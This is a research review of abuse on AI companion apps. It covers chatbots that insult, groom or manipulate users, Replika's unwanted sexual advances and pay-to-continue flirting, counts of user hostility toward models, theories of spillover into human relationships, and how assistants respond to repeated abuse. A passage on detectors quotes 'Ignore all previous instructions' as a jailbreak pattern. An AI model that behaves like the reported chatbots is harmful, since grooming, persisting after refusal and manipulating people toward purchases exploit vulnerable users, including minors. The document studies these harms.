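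A single team, which had spent years tracking misogynist communities, devised the test and chose which replies to quote. The results also depend on the choice of character, because users write the characters on Character.AI and CrushOn.AI, and a sterner one might have refused what these accepted. The test is good evidence that three popular apps could produce the quoted replies, but it can't be used to rank the apps.

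McGlynn and colleagues describe a more violent test by the writer Laura Bates, who introduced a rape scenario on the app EVA AI. The character said "no" and described itself shuddering, but it kept the conversation going, with the refusal as part of the scene. A search for words of refusal would have counted this chat as resistance, although the app had accepted the scenario.

### Characters that insult or control the user

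Some characters direct the abuse at the user. *Darling, Please Come Back Soon*, by the American campaign group ParentsTogether Action, describes the most detailed test of this, which used Character.AI accounts registered to children. In 2025, adult researchers working with Heat Initiative, another American campaign group, posed as five children aged 12 to 15 and told each character the child's age early in the chat. In about 50 hours with 50 characters, they logged 669 harmful replies, roughly one every five minutes.

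Several characters belittled or isolated the child. A pirate character told a 13-year-old that she was weak and, after she described symptoms of depression, that she was going to waste her life. Eeyore, the gloomy donkey from Winnie-the-Pooh, insisted to the same girl that the two friends who came to her birthday party were there to mock her. A character based on Doctor Who told a 14-year-old that the two of them had once been in love and that he used to hit the child. Another character, who was planning to run away with a child, said he would use a weapon if necessary to stop anyone taking her from him.

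The total covers much more than this kind of cruelty. The researchers classed 296 of the replies as grooming or sexual exploitation and 173 as emotional manipulation, and divided the rest between violence, mental health risks and hate speech. Their list of manipulative behaviour includes "mimicking human connection", which describes almost anything a companion does. After a 15-minute chat with each of the 50 characters, they dropped 24, mostly keeping those that asked questions and offered ideas of their own. In some chats the researchers raised sensitive subjects themselves. The rate of one harmful reply every five minutes is therefore a poor estimate of how often an ordinary child would have seen one.

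Character.AI's filters blocked some sexual messages, and a homework helper declined to buy alcohol for a 14-year-old. The worst replies are still damning, because they came from characters that each had at least 5,000 earlier interactions, and the company could see the registered ages of the accounts that received them. The test took place before the company banned teenagers from chatting with its characters.

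Some users seek out insults. Graphika found that online eating-disorder communities share characters that berate users about food and weight. The communities call this "meanspo", short for "mean inspiration", and one such character on Character.AI had more than 15,000 chats. A user's consent does not make the character safe, because the person asking for cruelty may be seriously ill. Consent also makes the problem harder to detect, because a system that relies on users to object may never flag it.

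### Products sold as targets for anger

Few products advertise themselves as something to insult or shout at, though a small app could easily escape notice. The products that come closest all have some other stated purpose.

Closure offers chatbots that play people who have "ghosted" the user, or cut off contact without explanation. When a reporter for 404 Media told its recruiter character about a long series of interviews for a job that went to an internal candidate, the character was contrite, as was every other one the reporter tried. The app presents itself as a way to make sense of ghosting and feel less alone, though someone could use it to berate an absent ex.

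Other products handle anger differently. *Show HN*, fengyiqicoder's launch post on a forum for programmers, introduced AnnaAi.App as a place to vent about a bad boss or a terrible day, rather than at the chatbot, which takes the user's side. In AngryGF, the chatbot plays a furious girlfriend whom the user has to calm down. heise online's *AngryGF* describes an exercise in which the man rescued his mother from a river before his girlfriend. AngryGF's founder told Dazed that the app was a safe space to practise communication and emotional intelligence.

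At least one developer took steps to prevent mistreatment of his chatbot. Steve Worswick, who created Mitsuku, believed that chatbots cannot suffer, but he told Experience Magazine (*When users get mean these chatbots sass back*, 2020) that he didn't want to make "a punching bag for abusive users". He also had a practical reason, since a log of twenty identical swear words didn't help him improve the bot.

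There may be little demand for a companion built to be abused because ordinary companion apps already let users create one. Shannon Vallor, a professor of AI ethics at the University of Edinburgh, said in a 2023 article carried by BusinessLIVE that many companions can be made more submissive or compliant, and that this was arguably "an invitation to abuse". Her standard is loose, since people might choose a compliant character because they are shy or tired of arguing, and a temperament setting is much less explicit than a menu that lists domestic abuse. But her point helps explain how a company could serve abusive customers without advertising to them.

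### The case for allowing abusive fiction

Fiction about abuse is lawful and common, and a rule that removed every cruel character would also remove the villains from crime stories and the violent husbands from family dramas. Many creators of disturbing characters label them so that users know what they are choosing, a custom taken from fan fiction. Graphika found that creators often used the tag "Dead Dove", a warning of potentially upsetting content, and judged that it was probably meant to protect users. Chub AI's category for domestic abuse can serve the same purpose. McGlynn and colleagues object that the site treats violence as a genre. They seem to be right, but the label also makes that genre easier to avoid.

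Role-play may also help some survivors of abuse, for instance by letting them rehearse a confrontation or control how a familiar scene ends. The audits don't show whether it does. McGlynn and colleagues decided that they could not interview survivors safely in five months, so they consulted support organisations instead. The other investigators were looking for harmful content and had no way to notice a benefit.

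Broad restrictions also have drawbacks for other adults. Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, and BusinessLIVE reported that this devastated many users, some of whom thought of themselves as married to their companions. Kuyda, Replika's founder, said the restricted model was "a lot safer and performed better" and that only a small percentage of users were upset, but her team restored the feature for some of them a month later. This restriction applied to erotic role-play in general, so it is only indirect evidence about how users would respond to a narrower rule against abuse.

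The legal part of the defence has limits, at least in England and Wales. McGlynn and colleagues argue that someone who shares a character built around rape, incest or child sexual abuse could be guilty of publishing obscene material, even if it is only text. They think a private chat with such a character could break a separate law against sending obscene messages over a public network, which applies even if no other person receives the message. They expect few prosecutions under either law and want new offences. The age checks that the Online Safety Act requires for pornography do not apply to text-only services.

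An essay from the Prindle Institute, an ethics organization, considers whether letting users abuse a chatbot might spare a partner or relative, while Vallor fears that users will carry demeaning habits into their relationships with people. Audits cannot settle this, because the investigators typed the messages themselves and did not study how the replies changed real users. The closest evidence of an effect is a remark by ParentsTogether Action that its adult researchers all felt some compulsion to chat for longer than they had intended.

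## What chat logs and user posts show about who abuses whom

Researchers have studied what ordinary users type by using archives of real chats and the screenshots and reviews that users publish. The largest archive discussed here comes from a site for comparing language models, while most of the material on companions is what users chose to share for their own reasons.

### Counting abuse in 1.5 million messages

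For *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) searched 777,453 English conversations for hostility towards the model. The conversations were with 25 language models between April and August 2023, on a demo page and on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models. Neither was a companion app, and many visitors came to test what they could make a model say. The average conversation had only about two user messages.

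The team ran two detectors over every user message. One was a lexicon, a list of word patterns for insults, threats, profanity and five other categories, including "jailbreaks", which are attempts to make a model ignore its rules. The other was an OpenAI classifier that labels harassing or hateful text. The two agreed on about 97% of messages, but only because both left nearly all messages unflagged. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.12. The classifier flagged only 3,240 of the 31,755 messages that the lexicon flagged.

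The classifier and the lexicon disagreed because they measure different things. A request for a racist joke is toxic but isn't aimed at the model, so the classifier flags it and the lexicon usually doesn't. The lexicon does flag "Ignore all previous instructions", which puts pressure on the model, but the classifier usually doesn't because the phrase contains no offensive words.

Together the detectors flagged 3.00% of user messages. To check for false alarms, Zeng and colleagues had another language model judge samples of the flagged messages, and one researcher rechecked 107 of its decisions. Multiplying the number of flags by precision, the share of flags that are correct, gives an estimate of the genuine cases.

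| Flagged by | Messages | Precision | Estimated genuine cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicon only | 28,515 | 39.5% | 11,263 |
| Both detectors | 3,240 | 35.0% | 1,134 |
| Classifier only | 13,244 | 8.1% | 1,073 |
| Total | 44,999 | | 13,470 |

Dividing 13,470 by the 1,498,473 user messages gives 0.90%. Messages that both detectors flagged were no more likely to be genuine than those only the lexicon flagged, and many were erotica or role-play full of swearing.

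Even 0.90% overstates verbal abuse in the ordinary sense, because it includes jailbreaks (0.35% of messages after correction) and pressure for sexual content (0.32%). Applying the same correction to the lexicon's flags for profanity, insults and threats leaves about 0.13% of messages, or roughly one in 800. These most resemble the insults in the 2022 Replika reports.

One of the researchers also read 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found mistreatment in four, all of them sexual requests or pressure through role-play. If that share held across the archive, it would add about 200,000 cases to the 13,470. The 29 messages came from a small part of the data, so they can't support a confident estimate for the whole archive. Still, the 0.90% figure estimates only the mistreatment the detectors caught, which may be a small part of the total.

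### Why some models receive more abuse

Harassment by users appeared in 0.54% of conversations with Claude 1, an early Anthropic model, and in 7.21% of those with FastChat-T5, a small open model. To test whether the difference arose because FastChat-T5 annoyed people more, Zeng and colleagues separated each user's first message, which can't be a reaction to anything the model said, from later messages.

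The harassment rate in first messages ranged from 0.20% to 7.03% across models, but after a reply it ranged only from 0.34% to 2.26%. Some of the first-message gap came from people pasting in the same prompts, but it was still wider than the gap after a reply once the team removed duplicates. The models therefore seem to differ mainly in which users they attract. Visitors may also have written harsher prompts for models they expected to comply, and the archive doesn't record whether a visitor knew which model they were using.

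The same caution applies to companion apps. If Chub AI turned out to have more abusive chats than Replika, its looser rules might have drawn people who already wanted such chats, without making anyone more abusive.

Such data can easily mislead. For example, the link between apologies and hostility reverses depending on whether replies or models are compared. Within conversations, a hostile message (by the lexicon's uncorrected count) followed 3.16% of the models' apologies and 1.66% of their other replies. After controlling for refusals, message length and position in the conversation, the odds of hostility in the next message were 1.56 times as high after an apology as after other replies. But across 24 models, those that apologised more often tended to receive less hostility after their replies, with a correlation of −0.47.

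A model that apologises more can receive less hostility overall, even if hostility follows apologies more often than other replies in every model. Suppose a polite model apologises in 20% of its replies, and hostility follows 2% of its apologies and 1% of its other replies. Its overall rate of hostility is 1.2%. A clumsy model apologises in only 5% of its replies, but hostility follows 6% of its apologies and 3% of its other replies, so its overall rate is about 3.2%.

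Zeng and colleagues suspect that empty apologies irritate people, since more than half of the genuine apologies they checked came with a refusal or no real answer. Another explanation is that models apologise when a conversation is already going badly. Controlling for whether the user had just been hostile cut the odds ratio from 1.56 to 1.25, so at least part of the effect seems to reflect existing anger. Only an experiment could show whether apologising after an insult leads users to insult a companion more.

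Profanity, insults and threats also became more common as conversations went on. In conversations with at least twelve user messages, the lexicon's uncorrected flag rate rose from 0.53% of second messages to 1.25% of twelfth messages. Companion chats can run to thousands of messages, which might give hostility more time to build up. But much of the anger at assistants is probably about failed tasks, and people rarely ask companions to do tasks such as fixing code.

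### What companion users post on Reddit

*Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 30,000 screenshots of exchanges with AI companions, which people posted in 2022 and 2023 on Reddit forums for apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Chai. The median exchange had five turns. The team used an OpenAI classifier to score each turn for harassment, violence, sexual content and self-harm. In 26.78% of the exchanges, at least one turn scored above 0.5 out of 1, which the team counted as extreme.

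A high score can come from a fictional murder or from a sex scene both parties were playing along with, so it does not mean that one party abused the other. The classifier in the Chatbot Arena study had the same weakness.

Chu and colleagues conclude that users "overwhelmingly" start the harmful exchanges, but their counts support a weaker claim. They recorded the turn at which a user or chatbot first scored above 0.5, and the table below totals their counts for the four turns they report.

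| Type of content | User, turn 1 | Chatbot, turn 1 | User, turns 1–4 | Chatbot, turns 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 827 | 679 | 1,947 | 2,339 |
| Violence | 662 | 623 | 1,476 | 1,909 |
| Sexual | 674 | 383 | 1,268 | 1,262 |
| Self-harm | 48 | 14 | 164 | 70 |

At the first turn, users have more first spikes than chatbots in every category, though only narrowly for violence. Over all four turns, chatbots have more first spikes of harassment and violence. Some of those are probably replies to a user who had already spiked, which fits the researchers' view that chatbots mostly react. But each screenshot starts where the user chose to crop it, so the insult that started a fight may have come earlier, from either side.

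The evidence that chatbots go along with abuse is somewhat stronger. The team had GPT-4.1 sort the chatbots' replies to extreme messages into five types. Chatbots "played along" with about 60–70% of sexual and violent messages and about 45% of harassing ones, and politely refused or deflected fewer than 10%. In one exchange, a user wrote that it was funny to laugh at minorities and the chatbot agreed. But another chatbot answered a crude insult by screaming in rage. The percentages are rough because GPT-4.1 matched human labels only 61.3% of the time.

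When Chu and colleagues grouped the comments under Reddit posts with extreme chatbot messages, humour and entertainment was the largest theme. People who want laughs have a reason to post the worst thing their chatbot said, and perhaps to provoke the chatbot first.

### When Replika was the abuser

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked only at what the chatbot did. For *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, they gathered 35,390 conversation excerpts, with accompanying posts, from 10,149 users of the main Replika forum on Reddit, covering 2017 to early 2023. They identified harmful behaviour by Replika in 10,371 of the excerpts (29.3%). The dates overlap with those of Chu and colleagues, so the two collections probably share some screenshots and are not fully independent evidence.

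"Harmful behaviour" here covers thirteen things, many of which nobody would call abuse. Replika's belief that the French Open is a golf tournament counts as misinformation, which makes up 18.7% of the harmful cases. The categories closest to abuse of the user are these:

| Behaviour by Replika | Cases | Share of all excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual misconduct, such as advances after a refusal | 1,678 | 4.7% |
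| Verbal abuse, such as calling the user worthless | 658 | 1.9% |
| Control, such as pressing the user to leave work early for its company | 639 | 1.8% |
| Manipulation, such as guilt or pressure to buy things | 365 | 1.0% |

Together they make up 9.4% of the excerpts, about a third of the headline figure. Another 825 cases involved "physical aggression", some also directed at users and others at fictional characters.

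Two people coded 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts by hand, and GPT-4o coded the rest. The people found harm in 454 excerpts, or 22.7%. A random sample of that size should be much closer to the 29.3% rate for the full set, so GPT-4o probably labelled harm more readily than the people did.

Zhang and colleagues also describe four roles that a chatbot can play. A perpetrator starts the harmful behaviour and carries it out, as when Replika insults someone unprompted. An instigator starts it by encouraging the user to act, for instance by recommending drugs. If the user starts it, the chatbot is a facilitator when it joins in or helps and an enabler when it approves or fails to object. These roles are useful for thinking about blame, but the researchers don't say how often Replika played each one. Users provoked some of its worst behaviour. In one popular challenge on the forum, they gave their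 Replika a virtual weapon to see what it would do, and some reported that it committed murder.

Zhang and colleagues say they did not study users' abuse of Replika, so their taxonomy provides little evidence of how common such abuse was.

### Complaints of sexual harassment

People who complain about an app have different motives from people who post screenshots to amuse others. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, collected 154,315 English reviews of Replika from the Google Play Store, written between September 2017 and October 2023. They kept 35,105 negative reviews of moderate length, used GPT-3.5 to find those that complained of sexual harassment, and removed 240 false positives by hand, which left 800 reviews.

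In 177 of the complaints, users described advances that continued after they had objected. Another 106 complained that Replika had sent sexual pictures or asked for photos of them, and 85 described safety features that failed. One reviewer had set Replika to be a brother to prevent flirting, but it still flirted. Twenty-one reviewers said they were minors. Nearly 40% of the complaints were too brief to classify by context.

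In 93 reviews, users said Replika began a romantic or sexual exchange and then asked for a subscription to continue, which the researchers call a "seductive marketing scheme". One reviewer reported that by the seventh message, the chatbot had said it "missed" them and prompted them to view blurred lingerie pictures.

The timing also suggests that product decisions mattered. Replika's avatars could send selfies from around September 2022, and male avatars could send erotic ones from December. Complaints of harassment peaked that month at 2.97% of reviews, before the press covered the story, and fell after the company restricted sexual features in early 2023. A sudden change in the character of Replika's users is an unlikely explanation for this pattern, but the link to selfies isn't certain because the company changed other things over those years, including the language model.

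The 800 reviews are about 0.5% of those collected, but this percentage does not measure how many users Replika harassed, because most people never write a review and some who felt harassed would have deleted the app instead. To save money, the team also dropped reviews longer than about 50 words, which may have included the most detailed accounts. The problem does not seem confined to Replika's early years. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, also reports that stating a boundary did not reliably stop unwanted role-play.

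### Why the sources seem to disagree

These studies seem to conflict mostly because each team counted different things. One found users abusing chatbots, another found chatbots abusing users, and the rates range from under 1% to almost 30%.

| Study | Unit counted | Share | Whose behaviour it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | User messages to general models | 0.90% after correction | The user's |
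| Chu and colleagues | Companion dialogues posted on Reddit | 26.78% | Both parties' |
| Zhang and colleagues | Replika excerpts posted on Reddit | 29.3% | The chatbot's |
| Namvarpour and colleagues | Replika reviews on Google Play | 0.5% | The chatbot's |

Three of the four teams measured only one party's behaviour, so their results can't show who behaves worse. The fourth, Chu and colleagues, compared both sides but worked from cropped screenshots.

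What users choose to share then skews each source further in its own direction. Someone who was propositioned by a Replika has good reason to say so in a one-star review, while someone who insults theirs every night has little reason to mention it. On Reddit, users may show off their own cruelty or the chatbot's, but they usually don't post uneventful chats.

The unit of measurement matters as much as how the sample was selected. If an app has 1,000 users who each send 1,000 messages a month, and ten of them send 100 insults each, then 0.1% of messages are insults and 1% of users are abusive. If every user instead sends one insult, the share of messages is still 0.1%, but the share of users is 100%. A rate per message or per screenshot can't distinguish these cases.

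Fiction makes the labels even less certain. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) collected 5.76 million descriptions of Character.AI characters and analysed 2,468 of them, a mix of the most popular and a random sample. Many were intimate characters, mostly boyfriends and husbands, who held power over the user, and a substantial number of the intimate scenarios involved violence or unequal power. These roles are nearly the reverse of those in the 2022 stories about men and their submissive AI girlfriends. A classifier would label a chat with a menacing mafia boss as the chatbot abusing the user, even though the user might have chosen the character because he was menacing.

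Users who choose an abusive character may not welcome everything it says. Kieserman and colleagues also read Reddit posts by Character.AI users and found that some thought the chatbots pushed sex and violence too far, while many others wanted more. The character descriptions can't show which users got more than they had agreed to.

### How common abuse is on companion apps

No published figure gives the share of companion users who abuse their chatbots or are abused by them, but the evidence shows that both happen on major apps. Hundreds of people independently complained that Replika made unwanted sexual advances. These advances were too persistent, and too closely tied to particular features, to dismiss as a few odd replies. The evidence that users abuse companions is weaker because most of it consists of posts by people who wanted an audience.

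The Chatbot Arena rate is not a reliable estimate of abuse on companion apps. Abuse might be more common there, because the apps offer a character to be cruel to and some advertise few restrictions, or less common, because many users are fond of their companions.

Donated transcripts come closer to the evidence needed. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied chat histories donated by adult users of Replika and Character.AI. They found signs of "relational harm", meaning bad experiences or consequences arising from the relationship, in 12 of 114 conversations (10.5%). But they were studying emotional overreliance and did not count users' abuse of the chatbot. They also excluded 41 transcripts that were purely role-play, because a character's lines don't reveal the user's own feelings. This suited their question but removed many of the conversations where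 simulated abuse would occur. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 donated transcripts and kept only 145 after excluding short chats and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity.

Donors also choose what to share, and a person who torments a companion may keep that private. Public archives have a similar problem. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that AI companies own and guard most chat data, and that WildChat, a public archive of over a million conversations, includes only people who agreed twice to release their chats and does not represent ChatGPT's users.

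A company could settle much of this by following the complete conversations of a random sample of accounts for a few months, including people who never post or complain. Trained readers would need to record who started each abusive exchange, whom it was aimed at and whether it was part of a story. They would also need to read a sample of the messages the software had classified as harmless. Reporting the results per message, per conversation and per user would show whether the abuse came from a few persistent abusers or from many people who lost their temper once.

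It isn't always clear from chat logs whether an exchange was play or abuse, so researchers could briefly survey the sampled users about whether they welcomed the chatbot's behaviour. Privacy is an obstacle, but Nguyen and colleagues reduced the risk by running their models locally instead of sending transcripts to an outside company. Replika already has software that labels some messages as insults. Its developers could publish a rough count without releasing any chats, provided they also checked how many labels were wrong.

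## Whether abusing a chatbot changes how people treat each other

The 2022 articles about Replika included two guesses: abusing a chatbot might be practice for abusing people, or it might be a harmless way to release anger. Others suspect that people who abuse chatbots were already hostile, or that most people keep how they treat machines separate from how they treat humans. Even a complete count of the insults on companion apps would not show whether the abuse affects anyone outside the chat.

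### Four accounts and their predictions

Knox and colleagues propose the rehearsal account as a hypothesis about companions that tolerate abuse. It depends on three premises: insulting a companion exercises the same habits of speech as insulting a person; the companion tolerates the insults, whereas a person would usually object or leave; and the habit returns with people in situations that resemble the chat. If all three are true, someone who abuses a companion for months should become harsher with people, and more so the longer the abuse continues.

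Knox and colleagues also worry about "tolerance of subordination". A user can end the relationship at will, rewind it to an earlier point or change what the companion remembers. Someone used to that much control might find it hard to negotiate with an equal, even if they never insult a chatbot.

*Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* (2024) proposes that users who see a chatbot as conscious draw on the same mental patterns, or schemas, that they use with people, so the way they treat one affects the way they treat the other. If so, the effect should be strongest in users who believe their companion has a mind, and more lifelike companions would make abuse more harmful.

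According to the release account, anger builds up, expressing it uses some of it up, and nobody minds if the target is a chatbot. If so, angry users who insult a chatbot should afterwards treat people better than equally angry users who don't. The users compared must be equally angry because angrier people have more reason to vent, so simply comparing those who vent with those who don't could make venting look harmful even if it worked.

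The selection account is that hostile people are hostile to people and chatbots alike. If so, chatbot abusers were already harsher with people before they installed the app, and taking it away would not change how they treat people. The separation account is that people know a chatbot is a machine and follow different rules with it. Someone could then abuse a Replika every evening and be kind to everyone else, without either behavior changing.

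More than one of these could be true. A hostile man might seek out a compliant companion and become more hostile through using it, while another user of the same app might treat the insults as a game.

### Were the abusers already hostile?

Strait, Contreras and Duarte Vela (2018), in *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality*, studied 40 Twitter users who had written to one of two well-known robots, Bina48 and Sophia. Half had written something dehumanising, a category that included calling the robot stupid as well as threats and racist remarks. The team read 50 of each person's other tweets from around the same time. About 15% of the robot abusers' tweets were abusive, compared with 3% of the other users' tweets.

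This fits the selection account, but Strait and colleagues point out that a passing bad mood could explain it as well as a hostile personality could. Rehearsal could also produce the gap, if abusing machines had made these people worse. Half of the tweets were sent before the message to the robot and half after it. Comparing the halves might have given a hint, but the team combined them.

People who are hostile to humans are not always hostile to chatbots. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), chatbots encouraged Reddit users who had posted toxic comments to reflect on their behaviour. Only 21% of the conversations included trolling or hostility, even though the subject was unflattering. The participants may have been on their best behaviour, but a simple version of the selection account would predict more abuse.

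### The sceptical case

*Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* (Lima and Morisseau, 2025) questions each step of the argument that insulting chatbots leads to harm. Companies keep their conversation logs private, so researchers have mostly sent scripted insults to assistants or asked people to judge such exchanges. Some real insults are probably jokes. Amazon's European stores offer amateur add-ons that make Alexa insult its owner, which suggests that some people enjoy trading abuse with a machine. There is also little evidence that people go on to treat each other the way they treat assistants.

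A 2008 study that Lima and Morisseau discuss gives some support to the separation account. Antonella De Angeli and Sheryl Brahnam analysed conversations with a chatbot called Jabberwacky and found that users were far more aggressive with it than people are with each other. The users' insults also differed from the way people curse a faulty tool. De Angeli and Brahnam concluded that users knew their words were harmless and treated the chatbot as "not quite an object and yet not quite human".

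Those transcripts show that people behave differently with a machine, but not how they treated other people afterwards. Jabberwacky was also much cruder than a companion that remembers earlier conversations. Lima and Morisseau acknowledge that people now talk to each other through screens much like the ones they use for chatbots, which could blur the boundary between the two kinds of conversation.

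A 2021 study covered by GeekWire suggested that children know to talk differently to virtual assistants and to people. But the children were also excited to try out on their parents a way of talking they had learned from the device, so some habits can carry over to conversations with people.

### Experiments on carry-over

*How Human Is AI?* (Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test. The researchers recruited 200 Americans with supervisory jobs to work with ChatGPT on two tasks for an imaginary toymaker whose product had caused health complaints. After ChatGPT's first answer, participants asked it to improve. The researchers randomly assigned them to praise it by telling it to feel proud, blame it by telling it to feel ashamed, express anger, or stay neutral.

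Everyone then had five minutes to answer an email from Jamie, an imaginary subordinate who admitted to forgetting a testing step before a product launch. The instructions contained the word "oblivious" in invisible white text, which exposed 19 people who had pasted them into an AI. Two raters who didn't know which group anyone was in scored 151 emails for negative emotion and hostility, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much"). Negative emotion averaged 2.21 after blame and 1.38 after praise, and hostility averaged 2.08 and 1.21.

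Bernays and colleagues conclude that people become more hostile after blaming ChatGPT, but a difference between the blame and praise groups can't establish that. If the neutral group's emails averaged 2.2 for negative emotion, the same as the blame group's, then blame changed nothing and praise made people kinder. If they averaged 1.4, the same as the praise group's, then blame accounts for the whole gap. An average in between would mean that both had an effect. The written results give neither the neutral group's average for the emails nor a test of blame against neutral, so any of these could be right.

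The experiment was also too small to reliably detect a modest difference between the blame and neutral groups. If the four groups were equal, each had about 38 people. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.65 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of research.

Even a clear effect of blame would tell us little about companion users. In the email task, the supervisors responded to poor work minutes after those in the blame group had told ChatGPT that its work was shameful. The wording may still have been fresh in their minds, and the effect could have worn off within hours. Their hostility was also brief, fairly mild and done on instruction. A man who chooses to degrade a companion every night for months has different motives and gets more practice.

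Dealing with an AI may change how people treat each other even when they aren't hostile to it. *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (2024) reports two studies, with 1,261 participants in total, in which people judged others more harshly after dealing with an AI than after dealing with what they believed was a human. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2026) found in two randomised experiments that exposure to AI changed how team members spoke and related to each other. If a study compared people who abuse chatbots with people who don't use them, any difference between the groups might therefore come from using a chatbot at all rather than from abusing it.

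*Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* distinguishes two ways that dealing with bots could change how people treat each other. People may repeat the particular behaviour they practised with a bot, or dealing with any bot, even a pleasant one, may reduce their empathy. In an earlier experiment, people who had dealt with an unfair algorithm became less willing to punish an unfair human. The paper notes that this result fits either explanation, because nobody in that experiment dealt with a fair algorithm.

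### What research on venting and video games can add

Research on anger counts against the idea that venting relieves it. *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (2024), by Kjærvik and Bushman, combined 154 studies with 10,189 participants. Calming activities such as deep breathing and meditation reduced anger and aggression by an average of 0.63 standard deviations. Activities that excite the body, such as hitting a bag or jogging, reduced them by 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. According to VCU Magazine, punching or kicking an object seemed neither to reduce anger nor to increase it, so the review also doesn't support the idea that venting makes people angrier.

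Typing insults at a chatbot is only loosely similar to hitting a punching bag, because it takes little physical effort and the chatbot answers. The researcher Luria has suggested that a target that reacts should give more relief, and designed a cushion that shakes when someone sticks sharp tools into it. *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* disagrees and argues that the evidence points to practice effects rather than relief. Nobody seems to have compared a chatbot that reacts to insults with one that doesn't.

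Writing down angry thoughts does seem to help if the writing is then discarded. *Anger is eliminated with the disposal of a paper* (Kanaya and Kawai, 2024) reports experiments in which participants received an insulting comment on something they had written, then wrote down what had happened and what they thought about it. Throwing the paper away or shredding it neutralised their anger, but keeping it on the desk did not. By analogy, typing a furious message and deleting it might relieve an angry user, but sending it to a companion app that saves it and brings it up the next week might not.

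Going over a grievance every night could also do harm. *Emotion Regulation and Aggression* (Smith, Jones and colleagues, 2025) combined 137 articles covering 252,605 people. People who handled their emotions in unhelpful ways tended to be more aggressive, with a correlation of 0.33. Helpful strategies had a much weaker link with lower aggression, and that link disappeared after a correction for bias. These correlations can't show that unhelpful strategies cause aggression.

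Lima and Morisseau compare fears about chatbots to earlier fears about violent video games. The best evidence on games is mostly reassuring. *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth* combined 28 studies of about 21,000 young people that measured aggression three weeks to seven years later. The better studies found negligible effects, according to Royal Society Te Apārangi's *No long-term link between video games and aggressive behaviour in youth* (2020). But another meta-analysis, by Hull, found a link that Scientific American reported as small but statistically reliable. Evidence on whether violent games numb players to violence is mixed. *Kill the Enemy*, a review of that research, cites a 2010 meta-analysis that found short-term drops in empathy and a later brain-imaging study that found none.

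Games are an imperfect guide to companions. Pressing a button to shoot a soldier is not practice for an argument at home, but a user who humiliates a girlfriend character writes sentences that would also hurt a real girlfriend, often in the same kind of messaging window. If rehearsing cruelty affects how people treat each other, the effect should be stronger with companions than with games. Still, both activities involve pretending. If years of pretend killing have negligible effects on most players, there needs to be separate evidence that pretend cruelty to companions does harm.

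### How a chatbot could respond to abuse

Designers have to choose a response to abuse before anyone has settled these questions. Knox and colleagues suggest consequences that escalate, such as a temporary timeout after an abusive exchange, or the companion engaging noticeably less until the user makes amends. But a companion that turns cold until it gets an apology would resemble the Replikas that upset their users by withholding affection. It might also reward the man who insulted his Replika one day and apologised the next, by making the reconciliation more satisfying.

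Lima and Morisseau think lecturing users is likely to backfire. In 2024 Amazon Italy and the charity ActionAid released an Alexa add-on that answered insults by explaining why they were sexist and how verbal abuse harms women. Such lectures can provoke reactance, the urge to resist when someone seems to be restricting one's freedom, and a user who feels it may become more abusive. Lima and Morisseau's evidence is indirect, because it comes from a study of 1,486 Chinese students who reacted badly to flattering statements about gender. They prefer neutral replies such as "This could be misinterpreted", though some users might find those patronising too.

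Experiments on politeness partly support the objection. In a study with 90 participants, Wen, Barton and colleagues (2022) found that requiring users to say "please" before a device would respond discouraged politeness. But *Excuse Me, Robot* (2020) cites research in which adults said "please" more often when Alexa rebuked them for leaving it out, though they also liked the assistant less.

Sympathetic replies have worked better. In *Please Be Nice*, Luo, Liu and colleagues had a robot respond to escalating bullying in a simulated encounter, and empathetic replies quickly reduced the bullying. In *Taming Toxic Talk*, hostility fell from 29% of conversations in the first wave to 11% in the second, after the researchers changed the chatbots' approach. The share in which users reflected on their behaviour rose from 12% to 34%, though the two waves may have differed in other ways. People who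 become nicer to a chatbot may not treat other people any better.

Current general-purpose models vary widely in how they respond to abuse. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent eight models a harmless request, such as help with code, followed by four increasingly abusive messages about the same task. Each model had 48 of these conversations, half in English and half in Chinese. The table gives the share of replies to the final, most abusive message that fell into each category.

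| Model | Ended the exchange with no way back | Stepped back but left a way to resume | Did some work on the task | Objected to the user's tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 25% | 13% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31% | 23% | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen3 Max | 27% | 35% | 33% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21% | 25% | 23% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 88% | 15% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 65% | 17% | 65% |
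| Grok 4.5 | 0% | 29% | 92% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 6% | 79% | 75% |

Gemini often ended the conversation in one sentence without mentioning the insults. Grok and GPT-5.5 usually objected and kept working, while the Claude models always offered further help but rarely gave any at that point. The figures for stepping back are the least certain because the software's classifications matched those of human readers less often for that behavior.

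Guey and colleagues used scripted messages, so they could not test which response makes a real user stop. The models also had no character to play, whereas a companion app can run on the same model with a system prompt that tells the character never to leave. An assistant can also pressure a rude user by withholding work, but a companion can withhold only its company.

### A trial that could decide between the accounts

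Researchers can't ethically assign people to months of cruelty, but they could recruit adults who already insult their AI companions, along with similar users who don't, and randomly vary how the app responds. Some companions would keep accepting abuse, some would object calmly and change the subject, and some would pause the chat for ten minutes without comment. An objection might teach users to behave better even if practising abuse has no effect, so the silent pause would help researchers tell the two explanations apart.

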